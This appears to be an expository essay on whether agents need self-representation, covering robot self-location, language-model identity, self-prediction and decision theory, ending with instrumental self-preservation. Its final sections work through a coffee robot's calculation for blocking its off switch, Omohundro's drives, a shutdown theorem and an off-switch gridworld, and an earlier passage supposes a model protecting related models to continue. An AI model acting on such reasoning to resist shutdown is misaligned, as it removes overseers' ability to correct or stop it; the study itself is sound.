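Engineers could run the warehouse this way. The dispatcher would broadcast "robot 7 takes the half-hour job" to all ten robots, and a radio chip in each one would discard messages addressed to other robots. Only robot 7 would act on the message, although nothing in its planning software represented it as robot 7. Its behaviour would still depend on its own address, but only implicitly, as the cheap vacuum cleaner's behaviour depends on its voltage.

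The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes several objections to this account. José Luis Bermúdez argues that François could have all the beliefs and desires on Cappelen and Dever's list and still not duck, because he might believe that he is not François, in which case their explanation would be incomplete. However, a paralysed man who believed "I am about to be shot" wouldn't duck either. Ofra Magidor points out that physical constraints can make people with the same beliefs act differently, which suggests that no list of beliefs and desires guarantees an action.

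Stephan Torre's objection is harder to answer. Suppose Anais has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know it. The action is in her inventory, but she won't perform it because she doesn't know it is one of her own options. An agent that chooses among plans has to know which actions it can carry out, whereas the radio chip only has to let the right message through.

Ruth Millikan takes a middle position. She thinks an agent needs an "active self-name", a name in its internal language for the individual whose behaviour it knows how to control directly. In the robot, this could be a link between the label "robot 7" in its map and the commands to its own motors. When the robot concludes "robot 7 should take the half-hour job", its motors start. Millikan denies that such a name is an indexical, because its reference doesn't depend on context, but it still counts as self-location.

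The robot can use a fixed name for itself because it is robot 7 all day, but no fixed name keeps referring to the present as time passes. Daniel Morgan argues that this makes the case for "now" stronger than the case for "I". The robot can store "robot 7 stops at noon" all morning, but to stop on time it needs something that changes as noon approaches, such as a clock.

Cappelen and Dever also give a general method for constructing counterexamples by removing the first-person belief and adding a god who causes the action that the belief would have caused. If François believes that François is in danger but doesn't believe "I am in danger," a helpful god sends him under the table. Such cases show that action without the first-person belief is logically possible. But engineers can't rely on a god to make a machine act, so they must connect its third-person beliefs to its actions in some other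 way.

### When wiring is enough

Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, rejects the idea that an agent needs an inner word for "I". A drinker who sees a full mug of beer in front of him learns something about himself, that he has a beer within reach, and stretches out his arm. Nothing in his visual experience has to stand for him, because his eyes show him only what is in front of him and his nerves move only his own arm. Perry had argued in *Thought without Representation* (1986) that a creature's states can concern the creature without representing it. He adds that this design is efficient because the same movement relieves a different itch in each person who scratches, so one evolved plan can serve millions of bodies.

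A simple controller for a robot arm works this way. A camera on the wrist measures the distance e from the gripper to a cup, and the controller moves the arm towards the cup at a speed of

$$u = k\,e$$

where k is a constant. If the cup is 10 centimetres to the left and k is 0.5 per second, the arm moves left at 5 centimetres per second and slows down as it gets closer. A factory could install this program in a thousand arms, and each copy would move its own arm without any variable for whose arm it was. The wiring settles that.

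If a technician swaps the motor cables of two arms, each controller will move the other's arm. Its commands will no longer change the distance it measures, but it has no way to represent the error. A machine with a variable recording which arm it controls could send a small test command, detect which arm moved, and correct the variable. An agent can therefore rely on wiring, without representing which thing it is, as long as the connections stay fixed and information arrives from its own point of view.

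In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, worked out what a robot needs to know when it plans. They represent a robot's knowledge as the set of all combinations of a possible world, an agent and a time that the robot cannot rule out. At eleven o'clock, robot 7's set would contain ten combinations, all with the same world and time but each with a different agent (leaving aside anything it doesn't know about the future).

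Lespérance and Levesque give the example of a robot on a grid that can move forward, turn, sense an object on its own square and pick it up. They count the robot as able to achieve a goal only if it knows that its action will achieve it. Suppose the robot is at position p with an empty hand and knows that there is an object at p. It may still be unable to pick up the object in this sense, because it may not know that it is at p. If it knows that there is an object where it is standing, it can pick the object up without knowing any coordinates. An earlier theory by Robert Moore required a robot to know objectively who it was. Lespérance and Levesque show that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. A robot may know that there is an object where robot 7 is, but not know that it can pick the object up because it doesn't know that it is robot 7.

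A robot that works from a map has to convert the map's coordinates into directions from its own position. If the robot faces at an angle θ, the conversion is

$$r=(x-h)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

where x is the object's position, h is the robot's own, and r is the object's position relative to the robot. Suppose the object is at (5, 3) and the robot is at (5, 2), facing at 90 degrees. Then r is (1, 0), which means one square ahead, so the robot should move forward and pick up the object. At 0 degrees, r would be (0, 1), one square to the left. Without h and θ, the robot could know every coordinate on the map and still have no idea which way to move.

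Lespérance and Levesque also prove that the robot can use a landmark to find h. If it knows that the only star-shaped object on the grid is at p, and it senses a star-shaped object on its own square, it can conclude that it is at p. With two identical landmarks, it would need more evidence. Their later paper, *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995), concludes that the knowledge required for action is generally indexical. But a robot with this knowledge may store only the numbers (1, 0), with no symbol for itself. The paper *Now* goes further, proposing that AI researchers build indexicality into the interaction between reasoning and acting, not into the language in which a machine represents its beliefs.

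Whether robot 7 has to represent its own identity therefore depends partly on how it receives the warning. If the operator had sent "shutdown at noon" over a cable connected only to this robot, the robot would not have needed to work out which robot the message was about. But the notice identifies the robot by number, so the robot has to connect that number with itself.

### Which later thing counts as the agent?

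Even after the robot knows it is robot 7, it has to work out what the shutdown means for its future. Engineers might move its running program to another power supply, restore a backup from the night before, start a copy in a new robot, or install a different program with the same goals. To judge whether it will continue to exist, the robot would need a rule for which of these later systems counts as itself.

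A restored backup also has to locate itself again. Perry mentions Rip Van Winkle, who falls asleep for twenty years and wakes up with his old beliefs, most of which are now false, such as his belief that he is a young man. If engineers restore Monday's backup on Friday, it may likewise start out believing that it is Monday. If they restore it to different hardware, it may also be wrong about which robot it is.

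Derek Parfit's division case shows why copying is harder to deal with. Surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and both people who wake up have his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, because they are two different people, and there is no good reason to pick one over the other. Strictly speaking, then, he no longer exists. But if only one transplant had succeeded, we would say he had survived, and it is hard to see how the success of the other could mean that he died. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to someone later, and it can hold between one person and two successors.

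A program can routinely be split into two copies, so a goal such as "I will exist tomorrow" needs a more exact definition than it usually gets. The table compares two definitions of this goal against a goal about the world. The delivery figures are invented for a case in which robot 7 has a worn battery.

| What happens at noon | Goal: this process keeps running | Goal: something keeps my memories | Goal: goods get delivered |
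|---|---|---|---|
| The process carries on in robot 7 | Achieved | All memories | 40 a day |
| Engineers restore last night's backup in robot 7 | Not achieved | All but this morning's | 40 a day |
| Engineers stop the process and start an exact copy in a new robot | Not achieved | All memories | 50 a day |
| Engineers install a better program with the same goals | Not achieved | No memories | 60 a day |

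An agent that values its memories ranks the new program last, while an agent that values deliveries ranks it first. The agent that values deliveries only compares how many each option would produce, so it doesn't have to decide whether the new program is itself. It may still have a reason to protect its own operation if it expects a replacement to make fewer deliveries.

The two kinds of goal also differ in how copies treat each other. Suppose two copies of robot 7 are running with only one charged battery between them. Let w be a complete history of the warehouse, including what happens to both copies. A goal about the world assigns one utility, U(w), to this history. A goal about the agent assigns a utility, U(w,i), that also depends on which copy i the agent is. If each copy wants itself to stay on, each prefers the history in which it gets the battery, so they disagree even though they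 run the same code. If both only want the goods delivered, and they agree about the facts, they will agree about who should get the battery.

A goal written in the third person can still be ambiguous about what must continue. A program with the goal "robot 7 stays on" might let engineers delete it as long as another program ran in the same chassis. If the goal were "I stay on", the program might accept being moved to robot 8, depending on whether "I" meant the process, its memories or its body.

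### One conversation, the weights or the character?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine these predictions. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. A company can load the same weights onto many computers and hold thousands of conversations at once. Successive replies in a single conversation may come from different computers, so a continuously running process is a poor candidate for what counts as the agent itself, though it is the most obvious candidate in a robot. The main alternatives are the conversation, the weights and the trained character.

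If the agent is a single conversation, its memories are the text so far. It can stop for a month and resume on another computer when the user returns. A user can also go back to an earlier message and ask for a different reply, which produces two conversations with the same past, so Parfit's division is an ordinary feature of the software. Deleting the text would end the agent, although the same weights would still be used in other conversations.

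If the agent is the weights, the end of a conversation ends only one of its many activities. If the company stopped running the model but kept the file, the agent would be inactive but recoverable, like a robot's backup. Further training is harder to classify. Under a strict definition, changing any number in the weights would end one agent and start another, while a looser definition would need some measure of how much change an agent can survive.

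The trained character is the pattern of manner, values and self-description that training gives to the model's usual replies. The same weights can produce another character when given different instructions, and a company can train new weights to produce the old one. So a character could survive the deletion of its original weights, or disappear while they are still in use.

What a goal of continuing would require depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose a model reads that its company will retire it on Friday. If the agent is a conversation that ends on Thursday, the news makes no difference. If the agent is the weights, continuing might require someone to keep the file or go on running it. If the agent is the character, it might be enough for the next model to learn the same values. A model that counted related models as itself might even protect them in order to continue.

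Instructions at the start of a conversation can connect the name in the news with the model that is reading it, much as a label connects robot 7 with its number. But the name may refer to the weights, the character or both, so giving the model its name doesn't establish which of these it is. The model is also wired so that each new word it produces goes into the current conversation. That determines which text the model is writing, but not which later thing it should count as itself.

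The same ambiguity affects the word "I" in the model's replies. Suppose the model writes "I will end tonight" in a thousand conversations. If "I" refers to the conversation, these are a thousand separate claims, some of which may be true and others false, but if it refers to the weights, they are one claim repeated a thousand times.

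## Must an agent reason about its own choices?

Once an agent has identified some later system as itself, it may also need to predict what that system will do. The value of a first step can depend on whether the agent will take the next one, as with the carpet that takes the vacuum cleaner two sessions to clean.

Philosophers discuss this problem using Professor Procrastinate, a character from a 1978 paper by Holly Smith. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), a student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. The student will get a first-rate job offer if Procrastinate agrees and reads the paper, but no offer if Procrastinate agrees and never reads it. If Procrastinate declines, the student will find a less helpful reader and get a second-rate offer. Procrastinate is able to read the paper, but after agreeing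 would not get round to it.

Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0, and let p be the chance that Procrastinate reads the paper after agreeing. Agreeing has an expected utility of 10p, so Procrastinate should agree only if p is above 0.6. This is roughly the view of *actualists*, who judge an act by what the agent would go on to do. *Possibilists* think Procrastinate should agree whatever p is, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts Procrastinate can perform.

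Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, defend actualism. An obvious objection is that it makes incompatible demands. Procrastinate, who would not do the work after saying yes, ought to say no, but also ought to say yes and do the work, since that would be best. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that Procrastinate ought to say no only because the work would not get done. If Procrastinate said yes and did the work, this reason would disappear, and Procrastinate would have done everything required. According to *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they also separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare. "Agree" is worth 0 if Procrastinate won't read the paper, but "agree and read it" is worth 10, so the answer depends on whether we are assessing a single step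 or a whole plan.

AIXI plans like a possibilist because it assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. The robot in Wyeth's example would therefore keep entering irradiated rooms while planning to behave properly. The assumption is harmless if the agent's goals and abilities stay the same. A chess program that looks five moves ahead assumes it will play its best move at each later turn, and it finds those moves in the same search. Planning always requires some assumption about later choices, but an agent needs a separate forecast of them only if it might not follow its own plan.

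### Can an agent contain a model of itself?

To forecast its own choices exactly, an agent seems to need an exact model of itself, which Demski and Garrabrant's size argument appears to rule out. A robot with 1,000 bits of memory would need all 1,000 to record that memory exactly, leaving no room to model anything else or to do the calculations a forecast requires.

The argument applies to a record of the agent's complete state, but a program can still have access to its complete source code. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as the material that the instruction applies to. Consider this sentence:

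> Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

A sentence can contain an instruction that, when followed, reproduces the whole sentence, including the instruction. Programs can also reproduce themselves, and one that prints its own code is called a *quine*. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises this idea. For any computable task that takes the text of a program as input, there is a program that performs the task on its own text. A program can therefore count its own lines, search itself for errors or simulate itself without storing a full copy of itself inside its own code.

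An agent can't always work out what it will do, even if it has its own source code. If it tries to find out by running a copy of itself, the copy will run another copy, and so on forever. A time limit stops this, but the agent may then have to guess what it will do.

Even with extra time and memory, no program can read the code of every robot and correctly predict whether it will turn left or right. An engineer could build a robot that runs the predictor on its own code and then turns the opposite way from the prediction. The predictor must either be wrong about this robot or never answer. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else.

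This shows that no predictor works for every agent that can consult it, but some agents can still predict themselves. A vacuum cleaner that always docks when its charge falls below 20 per cent can predict that it will dock, because the prediction does not affect what it does. If a robot does whatever the predictor announces, either "left" or "right" would be correct if announced. The predictor can then control the robot by choosing which one to announce, although Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's own pattern of responses determines which predictions can come true.

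### Escaping the contradiction by randomising

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by allowing some predictions to be random. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. The paper's oracle takes the code of a program and a number p, and answers whether the program will output 1 with a probability above p. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. The oracle is *reflective* because these rules apply even when the program in question consults the oracle itself.

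A contrary program can query this oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were 1, the program would never output 1, so the oracle should have answered no. If x were 0, the program would always output 1, so the oracle should have answered yes. The oracle must therefore answer at random, which it may do only if the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. So x is also one half, and there is no contradiction.

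A program can also use the oracle to estimate its own probabilities. It can ask whether a probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and halve the remaining range with each question. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program can get as close as it likes to the exact value but cannot determine it, because the oracle may answer at random when asked about that value. A contrary program would need the exact value to defeat the prediction.

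Reflective oracles also work for agents that predict one another. In matching pennies, two programs that can read each other's code seem to face a contradiction, because if either is certain to play one side of the coin, the other can exploit it. With a reflective oracle, each program plays heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that these agents play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The agents do not need a separate theory of players, because each treats its opponents as ordinary programs in its environment.

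No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate one by making successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. All the agents must also share one oracle, which is hard to justify for people or for machines from different makers. Reflective oracles therefore show that agents can consistently predict themselves and each other, but not that a real machine could do so exactly.

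### The five-and-ten problem

Even correct knowledge of its own code can lead an agent to a bad decision. In a problem that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. The agent has the code of two programs, one for itself and one for its universe. In plain English, they run as follows:

```
UNIVERSE
1  If the agent takes 10, pay 10.
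2  If the agent takes 5, pay 5.

AGENT
3  Search for proofs of statements of this form:
   "If the agent takes 5, the universe pays x, and
    if the agent takes 10, the universe pays y."
4  If the search finds a proof in which x is more than y, take 5.
5  Otherwise, take 10.
```

Lines 1 and 2 set the agent's payoff equal to the amount it takes. In line 3, x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. Line 4 has the agent take the five if it finds a proof that the five gives a higher payoff, which looks sensible. If the search in line 3 runs for long enough, the agent always takes the five. We would expect it to reach line 5 and take the ten instead, because no such proof seems possible.

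The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. In words, if a proof system can prove that a certain statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "If the agent takes 5, the universe pays 5, and if the agent takes 10, the universe pays 0." In the logic that the agent uses, a sentence of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. The argument then runs:

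1. Suppose the statement has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, line 4 makes the agent take the five.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of the statement is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. The whole statement is therefore true if it has a proof.

The agent's proof system can go through these steps itself, because it has the code of both programs. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement without the assumption in step 1. The search finds this proof, and the agent takes the five.

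The proof contains no mistake. Because the agent takes the five, the statement "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense. So is "if it takes the ten, it gets a million." The agent needs to know what *would* happen if it took the ten, and the logician's "if" doesn't express that. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a *spurious proof*. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent's choice keeps the statement it proved true.

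One possible repair is to have the agent search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that gives a payoff for each option. It would then take the ten, because the genuine proof is very short in a universe this simple. In a more complicated universe, the genuine proof gets longer but the spurious one does not, so the agent might find the spurious one first.

Replacing proofs with probabilities creates a similar problem. An agent that evaluates an act A by conditioning on it uses

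$$P(o\mid A)=\frac{P(o\text{ and }A)}{P(A)}$$

where o is an outcome. If the agent is certain that it won't do A, this is zero divided by zero. Adding a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but not necessarily sensible. Suppose a path to the left is worth 5 and a path to the right is worth 10. The agent believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would crash and get 0. Conditional on going right, its expected utility is therefore 0, so it goes left. As long as it reasons like this, only a cosmic ray will ever send it right, and its belief remains correct.

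An agent could instead try each option occasionally at random, and would soon learn that taking the ten-dollar bill gets it ten dollars. It must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it may treat experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Even unpredictable experiments can mislead. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its code. A random theft might go unpunished, which could teach the agent that stealing is safe, even though the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that stole as a matter of policy.

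The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues design avoid the problem by not reasoning from what they will actually do. Each one runs its model of the world with its own output replaced by each option in turn. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the ten-dollar bill might be worth 1 and the five-dollar bill 0.5. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(10)-u(5)+1}{2}=\frac{1-0.5+1}{2}=0.75$$

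and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The answer is yes, so the agent takes the ten. It would take the five only if the five had at least as much expected utility.

This works because the designers have told the agent which signal in the world is its own output. Demski and Garrabrant think that dividing the world into an agent and everything else is most of the difficulty, and that an embedded agent has to find that division from inside the world. The banknote example matters to them because people easily choose the ten and nobody can fully explain how, though they don't expect real machines to be baffled by it. The example suggests that an agent doesn't need to predict its own choice. Here it needs to know what each option would lead to, and knowing which one it will take only interferes with choosing.

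### Can a deliberating agent assign odds to its own choice?

An agent would avoid this problem if, as Spohn and Levi think it should, it assigned no probabilities to its own options. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, sets out their argument, which links probabilities to bets. Someone who thinks that rain is more likely than not should accept a bet on rain at even odds, whatever the stake, but the same isn't true of bets on one's own choice.

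Suppose a cup of tea is worth 5 to me and a cup of coffee is worth 4, and someone offers me a bet at even odds that I will choose coffee. If the stake is 3, I should accept and choose coffee, because 4 + 3 = 7 is better than the tea. If the stake is 0.3, coffee with the bet is worth only 4.3, so I should decline and have tea. The odds are the same in both cases, but my answer depends on the stake, so my willingness to bet doesn't show how likely I thought I was to choose coffee.

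This is a good argument against measuring such probabilities with bets, but it doesn't prove that they don't exist. A thermometer that heats the water gives a bad reading, but the water still has a temperature. Levi defended his view against Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Alan Hájek disagreed with it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He rejects arguments based on betting, agency and decision theory, and suggests several theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own options. In Vavova's summary, Hájek argues that the Spohn–Levi view conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences.

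Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of this disagreement is about terminology or depends on the model of the agent. For example, engineers could add a module to a warehouse robot that reads its logs and forecasts a 70 per cent chance that it will choose the long job. The forecast is meaningful, and the dispatcher might use it to schedule the other robots, but the robot doesn't need it to compare the expected utilities of its jobs. Whether the 70 per cent counts as the robot's own belief depends on how we define belief and whether we count the module as part of the deliberating agent.

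The dispute is also only about the options an agent is choosing between now. Procrastinate can therefore predict whether next week's reading will happen while deciding today whether to agree. But the difficulty returns if Procrastinate is choosing between whole plans, because "agree and read the paper" is then one of today's options.

### Agents built to predict themselves

Several variants of AIXI predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, which keeps two sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy. It updates its beliefs about its policy by observing what it does, much as it updates its beliefs about the environment. To choose an action, it uses

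$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where h is the history so far, ξ is its prediction of the environment and ζ is its prediction of itself. Q is the reward that it expects if it does a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. Unlike ordinary AIXI, it optimises only the current choice. Each choice is at least as good, by its own estimates, as what it predicted it would do, and the improvement becomes part of the record from which it predicts its later choices.

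Self-AIXI predicts its own actions to reduce the planning it has to do. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero use a similar shortcut when they train a network to imitate the moves found by their search. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. They also tested approximations of the two agents in five small environments, where the self-predicting one did better in three and equally well in two. These results are evidence that self-prediction can replace some planning, but not that an agent needs it, because AIXI, the theorem's standard of success, doesn't predict itself.

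Suppose Self-AIXI is in Professor Procrastinate's position and starts out believing that it would read the paper with probability 0.2 after agreeing. It values agreeing at 2 and declining at 6, so it declines. If it had agreed, it would have read the paper, because it would then have picked the better action. Its belief about itself is false, but if it always declines, it may never find out. The convergence proof excludes traps like this by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that it doesn't do much worse after actions it avoids than after the ones it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this is usually true. Wyeth and colleagues reply that nobody has shown it for any combination of policies and environments. They do fill another gap. The proof requires Self-AIXI's actual policy to be among its own hypotheses, and they use a reflective oracle to construct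 a set of policies that meets this requirement.

Self-AIXI's initial beliefs treat its policy and its environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant without this restriction, *joint AIXI*, which predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence, as if one set of rules produced both. Its actions then count as evidence about the world. Suppose one hypothesis predicts the environment well but gave the agent's last action a probability of 0.1, while a second hypothesis predicts the environment less well but gave that action 0.9. The action alone shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the second hypothesis.

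This can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a trivial environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider one in which every percept repeats the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match. Ordinary AIXI's predictor learns the rule whatever the actions are. The harmful sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses them. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself, so the result shows that its predictor isn't guaranteed to learn the rule for every sequence of actions, but not that the agent would behave badly.

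They also show that if the predictor scales up its probabilities at each step until they sum to one, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for environments with chance events. Scaling up also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the chance of death, so an agent using this predictor would need some other way to represent its own death.

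Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, design agents mainly to capture the connection between an agent's actions and its world. Each of these *embedded Bayesian agents* has hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. Its predictions become accurate only if the true universe is among these hypotheses. This is hard to ensure when the universe contains other agents that are predicting the first one, so Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles. They also see these agents as a theoretical model for current AI systems built on networks that predict both actions and observations.

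An embedded Bayesian agent can use what it knows about itself to predict similar agents. A preference for simple hypotheses encourages this. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing an agent and its copy might take only 1,010. Other things being equal, a universe with an agent and its copy therefore has a much higher prior probability than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove a general version of this result for universal priors. An agent's own choice can therefore be evidence about what others will choose, even if it has no effect on them.

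### Choosing alongside a copy

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays a game with a copy of itself. Each can cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs to the agent are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **The agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the other agent makes the same choice with probability q, whichever choice that is. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by conditioning on it, so the expected payoffs are

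$$EU(C)=3q+0(1-q)=3q,\qquad EU(D)=1q+5(1-q)=5-4q$$

Cooperating is better when 3q > 5 − 4q, which means q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With an exact copy, q = 1, so cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1. At q = 0.9, cooperating gives 2.7 and defecting gives 1.4. At q = 0.5, the other's choice is unrelated to the agent's, so cooperating gives 1.5 and defecting gives 3.

*Causal decision theorists* object that this confuses evidence with influence. People in hospital are less healthy than average, but cancelling an operation doesn't make anyone healthier. Likewise, the agent's choice to cooperate may be evidence that its copy will cooperate, but it doesn't change what the copy does. If the copy cooperates with probability r regardless of the agent's choice, the expected payoff is 3r for cooperating and 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r for defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + r, whatever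 r is.

Evidential decision theorists can reply that two copies that follow their advice get 3 each, while two that follow the causal advice get 1 each. Causal decision theorists accept these figures but respond that each cooperator was lucky to play against another cooperator and would have got 5 by defecting alone. For exact copies of a deterministic program, however, it is hard to make sense of one copy defecting alone, since the same code would have to produce different outputs from the same inputs. The causal argument depends on what would happen in a case that the agent may be able to prove impossible. The five-and-ten problem raises the same difficulty.

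The evidential argument also depends on how much the agent knows about itself. Suppose both copies run a program that cooperates with probability 0.9, using separate random numbers. If the agent knows this, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the copy's choice. Even evidential reasoning then favors defecting, which has an expected payoff of 4.6, compared with 2.7 for cooperating. If the agent instead knows only that both copies always cooperate or both always defect, its choice reveals the other's, and it should cooperate. If it knows exactly what it will do, it can't condition on doing the opposite. The evidential case for cooperation therefore works best for an agent that knows it resembles the other player but doesn't yet know what either will do.

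Reflective oracles can be used with either causal or evidential decision theory. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues use them with a causal rule and would defect, since mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues use them with evidential reasoning and can cooperate. Both kinds of agent can represent the other player accurately, but they differ in what they infer about the rest of the world from their own choices.

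Sometimes an agent also has to consider what it would choose in situations that never arise. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob's probability at one half and costs her 25 cents. But Bob is good at predicting Alice. If she shows every low card, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows any card. An agent that considers only the card in its hand will show a low one. To do better, Alice has to treat her choice as part of a policy that also covers the card she did not get.

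## Does self-preservation require a model of oneself?

The best-known argument that artificial agents will protect themselves needs much less self-reference than a game against a copy. It concerns *instrumental self-preservation*, which means protecting one's own operation because this helps to reach some other goal. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. It can't win games once someone has unplugged it, so it has a reason to prevent this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Omohundro called tendencies like this one "drives" because advanced systems will have them unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a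 wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, including staying in operation.

### The coffee robot's calculation

Suppose the robot fetches the coffee with probability 0.9 if it keeps running, and never if somebody switches it off. There is a 0.2 chance that somebody will. The robot can block the switch first, but the delay costs it 0.05, because the coffee arrives cooler. If fetching the coffee has utility 1, its two options are worth

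$$EU(\text{allow})=0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0=0.72,\qquad EU(\text{prevent})=0.9-0.05=0.85$$

so it blocks the switch. Now suppose that a second robot, just as good, takes over whenever somebody switches off the first. Allowing the shutdown is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.90, and the robot leaves the switch alone.

In general, let q be the chance of a shutdown, s the chance of success if the robot keeps running, r the chance that the coffee arrives anyway after a shutdown, and c the cost of prevention. Preventing the shutdown is better when

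$$q(s-r)>c$$

With the figures above, the robot has no reason to interfere with the switch if a replacement would succeed more than 65 per cent of the time. Without a replacement, it still leaves the switch alone if the chance of a shutdown is below about 5.6 per cent. If the replacement were certain to succeed, the robot would do better to switch itself off, as long as the penalty for doing so was less than 0.08.

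Whether the robot has a reason to stay on also depends on its goal. A robot fetching a single coffee loses that reason once the coffee is on the desk, because nothing that happens to the robot afterward can change the outcome. A robot that has to keep an office supplied with coffee never reaches that point.

This calculation refers to the robot in only one variable, which records whether the robot is running. The robot doesn't need to know that the variable describes it. Suppose the office manager might unplug the coffee machine, again with a probability of 0.2, and the robot could guard the plug at a loss of 0.05. The calculation is the same, so the robot would guard the plug. It protects itself and the machine because the coffee depends on both.

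More elaborate self-protection needs richer models, though not always of the agent itself. Omohundro expected the chess robot to break into other machines and make copies of itself. To have a reason to do this, the robot would have to predict that a copy on another machine would also play chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, adds a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the robot, which gives the robot a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. For this plan, the robot needs a better model of the roboticist but not of itself.

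Omohundro treats self-modelling as a separate drive. He argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, because both help with almost any goal. If that is right, capable agents will often have self-models, but it doesn't follow that they need them to protect themselves, since the coffee robot's calculation works with or without a self-model.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out. In his setup, an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or make it less likely that anyone will press it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't care for its own sake whether it has interfered with the button. Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects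 to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after the button is pressed.

Thornley also assumes that the agent predicts what it would choose next after each available action, which is self-prediction. This is less obvious in the coffee robot's case because the figure of 0.9 already accounts for everything the robot will do on the way to the kitchen. If the robot expected to get distracted by a dirty floor, the figure would be lower, and so would the value of staying on.

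### Learning to avoid an off switch

An agent can come to protect itself without having a variable for whether it is running. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of gridworlds, small test environments in which an agent moves from square to square. In one, the agent must go down a narrow corridor to reach a goal. In half of the episodes, an interruption stops it from moving until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by detouring to press a button.

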